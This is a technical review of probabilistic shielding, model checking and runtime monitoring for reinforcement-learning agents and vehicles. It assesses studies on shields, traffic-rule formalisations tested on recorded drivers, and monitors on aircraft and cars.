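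The program can estimate the probabilities in three ways. One produces single numbers and ignores their uncertainty. Another uses Hoeffding's inequality. The default method, linearly updating intervals, starts from a wide range and averages it with the data. For example, suppose an action has two outcomes, each with a starting range of 0.1 to 0.9 that counts as much as ten observations. If one of them follows in nine of 90 attempts, its range becomes

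(10 × 0.1 + 9)/100 = 0.10 to (10 × 0.9 + 9)/100 = 0.18

Hoeffding's inequality gives a range from almost 0 to 0.24 for the same data, even at 95% confidence for a single transition. The default range is narrower, but it has no guaranteed probability of containing the true value.

The default system therefore has no statistical guarantee from finite data. Hoeffding's inequality would supply one for the model, but it would not make training safe, because the agent sometimes ignores the shield and chooses at random. With a 5% chance of this at each step, the chance of at least one random choice in a 20-step episode is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeated checks weaken the guarantee further, because the confidence level applies to each check separately and the algorithm does not divide δ among them. For ten shields to all be correct with 90% confidence, each would need about 99% confidence.

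Brorholt and colleagues tested five environments with 202 to 2,000 states and repeated each run 100 times. In most of them, the agent had about as many accidents during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. The disadvantage of having to learn the model was clearest in an environment called gravity, where the agent collects rewards near a well that can pull it in.

| Agent in the gravity environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
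|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield, default settings | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5%. The limit applies to each action and isn't enforced when the shield has to fall back on the safest actions available, as it did most of the time in this task. The robust shield's caution also unexpectedly kept the agent on a mediocre route. The agent had found this route early and collected data on it, which made it look safer than the untried alternatives.

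A faster verifier would allow more frequent checks, but these trials do not show that checking more often would help. The table gives the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

| Environment | Check every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
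| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

Checking every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 made the aircraft and antlion policies less safe. It raised the reward in the sinkholes environment and lowered it in gravity. In the fifth environment, crossroads, the interval made no difference. One likely reason for the worse results is that an early check relies on little data and can commit the agent to a poor route. Each new shield also changes which actions are available, so the agent has to relearn part of its policy.

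The look-ahead horizon mattered more at the crossroads, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip. The agent took the risky road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes when the horizon was 75 steps or fewer, but took the safe road and was never unsafe when it was 100 steps or more.

### Robust shielding with a limit on total risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give up learning during operation to get a much stronger guarantee. Before training starts, their program uses a simulator to sample every action in every state, builds the interval model and computes one shield. The rule can be any LTL safety formula, and the guarantee limits the probability of breaking it over the whole run.

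The shield stores a risk budget and the current state of the rule's automaton. Before each action, the agent divides the budget among the possible next states. Each state's share must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the worst-case average of the shares must not exceed the current budget.

Suppose the budget is 20%, and an action may take a robot to a ledge, where even the safest behaviour has a 50% risk of a fall. The data put the probability of reaching the ledge between 0.1 and 0.3, and every other outcome is free of risk. The worst case uses 0.3 × 50%, or 15 percentage points, so the shield permits the action. The program then adds the remaining five points to every possible next state. The robot continues with a budget of 55% on the ledge or 5% elsewhere, and the worst-case average is

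0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 5% = 20%

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe, and that for every safe policy the shield permits one that earns nearly as much reward, as long as the shield's view of the environment includes everything an optimal policy depends on. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and never interfere with a safe agent, because here the agent has to commit itself in advance. In the example with two rooms and a 50% limit, a robot that intends to take the bad exit only on the left assigns 100% of risk to the left room and none to the right before the coin toss. A robot that would take it in both rooms would have to assign 100% to each, which would exceed the limit.

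| | Adaptive shielding | Robust shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | The agent's own training episodes | A simulator, before training |
| Possible transitions | Known | Known, or unknown with a known minimum probability |
| Rule | Stay in safe states for h steps | Any LTL safety formula |
| Limit | Risk after each action | Total risk over the run |
| Checks | One full check every 1,000 episodes | One full check |
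| Guarantee during training | None with the default settings | Yes, at the chosen confidence |

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, at 95% confidence and with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. The robust shields met the required probability in all reported tests. Shields that used single estimated probabilities often failed to meet it with small and moderate samples, although their agents frequently earned high rewards. As the samples grew, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield built from the true model.

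The proof is stronger evidence here than the trials. The researchers trained each agent three times and used 15 episodes for each evaluation. A policy that breaks its rule in 10% of episodes would still complete 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five.

### What the guarantee means

A guarantee from an estimated model depends on both the probability that the model is wrong and the probability of a violation if it is right. If an engineer has 95% confidence in the model, and the shield limits the total risk to 5% when the model is right, the overall chance of a violation could still be nearly 10%, because nothing limits the risk when the model is wrong.

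The two kinds of failure also affect a fleet differently. If 1,000 cars use a shield based on a correct model, each has its own risk of up to 5%, so about 50 might break the rule, whereas an error in the model would be present in all 1,000 cars.

The confidence level accounts only for the chance that the samples were unrepresentative by bad luck, not for brakes that wear out after data collection or a simulator that differs from the road. More data from the same source would make such a model more precise but would not correct these errors.

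Hamel-De le Court and colleagues rule out outcomes that have never occurred by assuming that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability, as in the earlier example of the exit that might never open. Suppose that minimum is 1%, the model has 1,000 states and four actions, and the program does not know which transitions exist. If an action leads to the same state every time, it must be tried 1,880 times before their bound rules out any other outcome with 95% confidence for the whole model. An outcome with a probability of one in a million would break the assumption, and the shield could miss it.

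Until there is enough data, the ranges are so wide that almost every action looks dangerous. Robust shielding then produces no shield, as happened with small samples in one version of Pac-Man, and the program has to collect more data. Adaptive shielding falls back on the actions that look safest. If all actions look equally bad, it permits them all, so the agent has the least protection while it is still inexperienced. An optimistic shield starts by permitting almost every action. Galesloot and colleagues use an existing controller wherever data are scarce, after removing the actions their shield blocks. Starting with a tested controller in this way is the most plausible approach for a physical vehicle.

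### Earlier systems that used checks to steer training

The shields above count transitions of the environment, and these counts stay valid when the policy changes. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) instead counts how often whole episodes obey a rule. Its requirement has the form "obey the rule throughout the episode with a probability of at least 85%, and be 98% confident of this". The rule is an always-formula over a fixed number of steps, not full LTL.

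Bayesian model checking first treats every possible success probability as equally plausible. After s successes and v violations, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1, and the confidence is the share of that distribution above 85%. With 90 successes in 100 episodes, the confidence is 91%. At the same success rate over 1,000 episodes, it is above 99.99%.

The training program uses this confidence to set λ, the weight on reward, while 1 − λ is the weight on avoiding violations:

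λ = max(0, confidence − 0.98) / 0.02

At 91% confidence, λ is zero and the agent learns only to avoid violations. At 99% the two goals have equal weight.

The counts carry over from one policy to the next, which is a weakness. Suppose the agent obeys the rule in 95% of its first 10,000 episodes and then changes to a policy that obeys it in only 70%. The combined success rate stays above 85% for about 6,700 more episodes, so the program keeps rewarding a policy that breaks the requirement. Belzner and Wirsing acknowledge that estimates made during training need care because the policy keeps changing. Their printed algorithm also subtracts the running total of successes when it updates the violation count, probably by mistake, and this soon makes the violation count negative.

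For this reason, the separate verification after every 1,000 training episodes starts with fresh counts and a fixed policy. It is a full check, but it can be quick, because 24 successful episodes in a row are enough for a positive verdict on the 85% requirement.

In a simulated task of following a moving particle without touching it too often, the share of successful episodes settled just above 85% during training. Results of the separate checks improved over time, but some policies still failed them. In a second task, getting past a moving obstacle, early failures stayed in the counts and made the agent's confidence too low. The method has no proof of convergence, and it only penalises violations during learning rather than preventing them.

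Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, avoid mixing policies by estimating a model of the environment. Their program groups similar states into boxes and labels each box safe or unsafe. When the agent breaks the safety requirement too often, a model checker searches the model for a counterexample, here a small part of the model in which the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds the limit. The agent then practises in a simulation of that part, with a penalty for each unsafe state, before returning to the real environment.

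If a driving agent kept sliding off one bend, for example, the counterexample would contain the approach to the bend and the actions that lead off the road. The agent could repeat that situation many times without driving the rest of the route. The program can also exclude actions it has already selected and search again, which gives the agent a different failure to train on.

The program checks a bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, not full LTL. It updates its model incrementally, splitting a box of states when the agent finds an unsafe one in it, but the search for counterexamples appears to start from scratch each time. The program treats all unexplored states as safe, so the model can include a danger only after the agent has encountered it.

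Ji and Filieri report an average improvement of 40.3% over standard learning algorithms and 29.1% over earlier related methods. They describe these figures in one place as a reduction in violations and in another as an increase in the safety rate. The two measures can differ considerably. For example, if the share of safe episodes rose from 20% to 28%, the safety rate would be 40% higher but violations would be only 10% lower.

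The adaptive and robust shields of 2026 also learn a model of the environment, but they add error bounds to it and use it to block actions instead of adjusting training.

### Checking a trained policy

A shield limits what an agent may do, but an engineer may also want to know how safe the agent's policy is. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, calculate this for policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. Their method needs an exact MDP with finitely many states and a policy that depends only on the current state.

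The policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. For each pair of states, the verifier multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action leads from the first state to the second, then adds the results. In the paper's example, the policy chooses "up" in state A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2. This contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B. The size of the neural network does not matter, because the verifier only needs its output in each state.

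If a training update raises the probability of choosing "up" to 0.4, the contribution becomes 0.08. The new policy produces a different Markov chain, and the verdict on the old chain doesn't apply to it, so even a small update can make a new check necessary.

Gross and Spieker compared the full calculation with an approximation that always follows the policy's most likely action.

| Task and property | Most likely action only | Full policy | States, full policy | Time, full policy |
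|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 0.70 | 0.70 | 496 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.00 | 1.00 | 40,960 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, the approximation gave no risk of collision, although the actual policy was certain to collide eventually. The property has no time limit, so an occasional unlikely action is enough to make a collision certain. All three properties are probabilities of reaching certain states, not full LTL formulas.

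Gross and Spieker call their construction incremental because it adds states only as the policy reaches them. It does not reuse results from an earlier policy, so each update requires a full check. They trained the avoidance policy for 7,749 episodes, and checking it after each one would take about 119 days at 1,325 seconds per check.

Much of this work looks reusable. The full policy reached as many states as the MDP contains, so an update that leaves every action with a nonzero probability changes the chain's probabilities but not its states. Building and checking the avoidance MDP without the policy took only two seconds, which suggests that nearly all the time was spent querying the network one state at a time. A verifier could keep the states and transitions and recalculate only the action probabilities, perhaps for many states at once. A typical network update would still change the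 final probability calculation almost everywhere, but that stage took a negligible share of the time, according to Gross and Spieker.

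## Evidence from recorded traffic, robots and aircraft

Most real-world evidence about temporal-logic checks comes from recordings of human drivers and from monitors on aircraft and vehicles. These sources show how written rules and monitors perform with real roads and sensors, but not how well a learning agent behaves under such a check. Few field results address that question.

### Motorway rules and human drivers

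In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the LTL operators. They drew on legislation, court decisions and advice from lawyers, then checked the rules against recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
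|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Stay within the speed limit | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without a reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop; do not reverse or make a U-turn; leave an emergency lane | 100% each |
| All of these rules | 36.56% |

The separate violation rates add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of the vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% can have broken more than one. Bad driving by a small group therefore does not explain the last row. A likely reason so few vehicles broke more than one rule is that a driver stuck close behind another car has little chance to speed.

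The perfect scores are weak evidence because the recordings contained no traffic jams or other situations that would test those rules. A rule such as "if there is a jam, leave an emergency lane" is true of every trace without a jam. Rules about other rare events are hard to test for the same reason. Gressenbuch and Althoff point out that recorded datasets seldom contain critical situations.

The result for safe distance depends on numbers that the law doesn't supply. If the follower drives at speed v and the leader at speed w, the required gap is

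v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vt

where a and b are their strongest possible braking and t is the follower's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², b to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. Two cars at 120 km/h then need a gap of only about 13 metres. With a reaction time of one second, they would need about 36 metres, and more drivers would presumably fail. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may suit an automated car, but it is generous to a human driver.

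### A stop sign in real traffic

The stop-sign rule has had a similar test. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, applied a stricter version to recordings from two German intersections. Leaving out an exception for traffic lights, their rule is

`G(passes_stop_line => O(G[0,3s](line_within_1_m and standing)))`

The operator O means "at some time in the past". A car may therefore cross the line only if it has stopped less than a metre before it and stood still there for three seconds.

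About 90% of the vehicles obeyed the rule, but most of them counted as obeying only because they never passed a stop sign. If fewer than half of all the vehicles passed one, more than a fifth of those that did broke the rule. Most violators rolled through slowly, and some stopped on or just past the line.

Careful drivers can break the rule too. Someone who stops for five seconds 1.5 metres before the line, looks both ways and drives on violates it, because the car never stood within the last metre. So does someone who stops in the right place for two seconds. The German regulation requires drivers to stop and give way, but the researchers chose the three-second and one-metre thresholds. An agent trained or shielded with this rule would have to meet both thresholds, whether or not they make the crossing safer.

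The rule is also more lenient than the LTL version because it counts any speed up to 0.1 m/s as standing still, to allow for measurement error. A car that creeps at 0.09 m/s for three seconds moves 27 centimetres and counts as stopped, although the original rule requires an actual halt.

### Counting violations in merging traffic

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, came closest to running a stepwise LTL check on real traffic. They compiled each rule into a deterministic automaton and ran the monitor one time step at a time on recordings of a motorway merge in Germany and another in China. Again the drivers were human and the monitor only observed, so its checks had no deadline.

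About 1% of the vehicles in the German recording and just over 2% in the Chinese recording broke the zipper rule, under which cars from two lanes take turns to merge. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. These shares of time aren't comparable with the 37% of vehicles in the motorway study, where a vehicle counted as a violator if it tailgated even for a moment.

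The choice of measure can even hide a violation. In roughly a quarter of lane changes, the driver left too little room for the car behind. But the monitor evaluates this rule only at the instant of the lane change, so the violations take up almost none of the total driving time. Similarly, if a designer gives an agent a small penalty for each unsafe time step, the agent would receive very little penalty for a dangerous lane change.

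The recordings also exposed errors in the definitions of the propositions, which Esterle and colleagues then corrected. They note that a violation rate near 100% probably means the formula is wrong rather than the drivers.

Traffic laws can themselves conflict. German regulations give traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, but the zipper rule requires drivers in a continuing lane to let others in, and neither rule is written as an exception to the other. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes such conflicts as common in real driving and discusses planners that relax the less important rule. Without a ranking of the rules, a shield that enforced both could block every action.

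### Monitors on aircraft and drones

R2U2 is a monitor for unmanned aircraft that checks formulas in metric and mission-time temporal logic and combines the verdicts with a statistical model to diagnose faults. In *Runtime Analysis with R2U2*, Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier (2016) demonstrated it on an "iron bird", a ground rig that includes the aircraft's processor. R2U2 can run on its own configurable chip, where it takes no computing time from the flight software. Researchers have run an early version on real flight data from NASA's Swift aircraft. Schumann and colleagues also tested R2U2 as a security monitor, using simulated attacks on NASA's DragonEye aircraft.

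Other groups have put monitors on board aircraft. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a hardware monitor built into super-ARTIS, an unmanned research aircraft. Its specifications are written in RTLola, a language for computing with streams of sensor values, rather than in LTL. The monitor does not interfere with the systems it observes, and its designers can prove in advance that it won't fail during operation. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a later project with the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter, in which a monitor sent its findings to the remote pilot's ground station during a test flight. The paper treats automatic responses to such findings as a next step.

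NASA introduced its hazard monitoring in stages. According to Ancel (2024), the programme ran more than 100 flight experiments. At first, the on-board system proposed and recorded evasive manoeuvres, but the aircraft did not carry them out. This is a safe way to find false alarms, and it would also suit a shield for a learned controller. This method can't show whether a manoeuvre would have worked, because the aircraft stayed on its original course.

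These tests evaluated monitors, not learning agents. They support the claim that a monitor can run alongside flight software without disturbing it, but in most of them a wrong or late verdict could not affect the flight.

A check that intervenes has to meet a stricter standard than one that only observes. In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) present a program that changes a vehicle's planned path when it would break a traffic rule. The program determines whether and how it can repair the path, instead of planning a new one from scratch. This saves computation for the same reason that rechecking does. They tested the repair in simulators and in the real world, and report that it works in real time. Their result does not cover training the planner that produced the path.

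### A two-hour drive

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports the clearest timing result from a physical vehicle. Its monitor checked 60 specifications 85 times a second during a 120-minute drive without missing a deadline. The specifications use a probabilistic form of signal temporal logic, which can express rules such as "the probability of keeping a safe distance for the next ten seconds is at least 0.99".

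Two hours is a short test for a safety-critical system. Even if misses occurred at random once every 40 minutes on average, a drive of that length would have a 5% chance of showing none. The paper's other timing figures are inconsistent. For the same comparison with RTAMT, an existing monitor, the speed-up is 14 to 31 times in the text and 35 to 63 times in the table. The drive tested only the monitor's speed, so it provides no evidence about how a learning agent responds to the monitor's verdicts.

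### Propositions from uncertain sensors

The proofs about monitors take the propositions as given, but on a real machine a program has to compute them from sensor readings and can get them wrong.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) measures such errors in a simple simulated navigation task, where the true state is known. The monitor's propositions depend on embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its input. For rules about reaching and avoiding places, the monitor agreed with the true verdict in more than 96% of cases, but its F1 scores, which account for both missed events and false alarms, were only 0.80 to 0.85.

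Both figures can be right if the events are rare. Suppose an event occurs in 10 of 100 runs, and the monitor detects it in eight of those runs and raises false alarms in two others. The monitor agrees with the truth in 96 runs and has an F1 score of 0.80, but it misses a fifth of the events. If the event is entering a forbidden area, the misses matter far more than the overall agreement.

SENTIL takes the uncertainty into account in three steps:

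1. Before operation, it compares sensor readings with known true values and fits a probability distribution to the errors.
2. For each new reading, it uses this distribution to generate many possible true signals.
3. It evaluates the formula on each signal and reports the share that satisfies it, with a confidence interval.

This interval covers only the error from using a limited number of signals. As with the estimated models in the previous section, using more signals would not correct a mismatch with reality, for example if the calibration took place in dry weather and the sensor performs worse in rain.

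How long an error lasts also matters. Suppose noise has a 1% chance of making a safe gap look unsafe at any one reading. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 readings over ten seconds look safe is 37%. If the error stays the same for the whole ten seconds, the probability is 99%. The distribution of single errors is the same in both cases, so an engineer would also have to measure how errors change over time.

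### Events between two samples

A monitor receives readings at intervals, and a proof that its verdicts are correct applies only to those readings. Quansah and Bonnah note that at 20 readings a second, the latest value can be up to 50 milliseconds old. A faster monitor would not have newer data, because at 85 checks a second it would check each reading about four times.

A monitor can miss a violation that happens between readings, as the German stop-sign rule shows. The formula counts a car as crossing the line when the line is less than a metre ahead at one reading and no longer ahead at the next. At 50 km/h and ten readings a second, a car travels 1.39 metres between readings. If it is 1.2 metres before the line at one reading, it is past the line at the next, and the monitor misses the crossing. This would happen in about 28% of crossings at that speed. The faster a car runs the sign,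 the more likely the monitor is to miss it.

The fault is in the proposition, so a better automaton would not correct it. An engineer could make the zone before the line longer than the distance a car can travel between readings, or compare the car's positions at consecutive readings.

### When the machine differs from the model

Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017), in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, propose checking a robot's software against a model before operation and monitoring the robot while it runs. *Programming Safe Robotics Systems* explains that both are necessary because a model of the low-level controllers, which often use machine learning, is only approximate. A successful check cannot give full assurance about the real robot, so the paper proposes a monitor for the model's assumptions and a recovery procedure that brings the robot to a safe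 state when an assumption fails.

A model checker's proof may depend on a drone always staying within two metres of its planned path. If a gust pushes the drone three metres away, the drone may not have broken any rule yet, but the proof no longer applies. A monitor can report this at once, but the recovery procedure still needs enough time and space to work, and it depends on its own assumptions.

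*Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (2021) combines a drone planner with monitors whose execution time and memory use have guaranteed limits, and demonstrates them in real and simulated flights. Without such monitors, a drone can carry out every step of its plan and fail at the task without anyone noticing, because one of the plan's assumptions was false. The drones followed computed plans, so the flights too are evidence about monitoring but not about reinforcement learning.

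Learning makes the mismatch harder to control because the agent's behaviour changes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A verifier that relies on the model would approve the route. Delgrange argues that the verifier should mark such places as uncertified until there is enough data. The robust shields in the previous section similarly block actions with wide probability ranges, but so far only in simulation.

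### Learning agents on physical machines

The Waterloo car used a hand-coded planner on the 100-kilometre public-road drive mentioned in the WiseMove papers, so the drive is not evidence for WiseMove's learned planner or for the verifier that helped to train it. Lee and colleagues' 2019 slides show the planner used on that 2018 drive and label it "No learning component". WiseMove imitates the structure of the car's software but replaces the hand-coded planner with neural networks. Its learned policies drive a simplified model of a vehicle, and the slides list realistic vehicle dynamics and the step from simulation to reality as future work.

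Yüksel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that safety and operational constraints still limit the use of reinforcement learning on real systems, and they tested their own shield in simulation. No known trial on a physical vehicle, robot or aircraft reports both how often a shielded or monitored learning agent broke its temporal-logic rules and whether the checks ran fast enough for its control cycle. Such a trial may exist, but the low violation rates reported so far for learning agents come from simulators.

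Monitors have succeeded on conventional aircraft, but those results may only partly apply to learned policies. A stepwise monitor takes the same time to run whether a neural network or a hand-written program chooses the actions, so the timing results should largely carry over. The violation rates may not, because learned policies often perform poorly in conditions that differ from their training, as Manganaris and colleagues point out. A shield would then have to intervene more often than it did in simulation, and in the conditions where its own model is least reliable.
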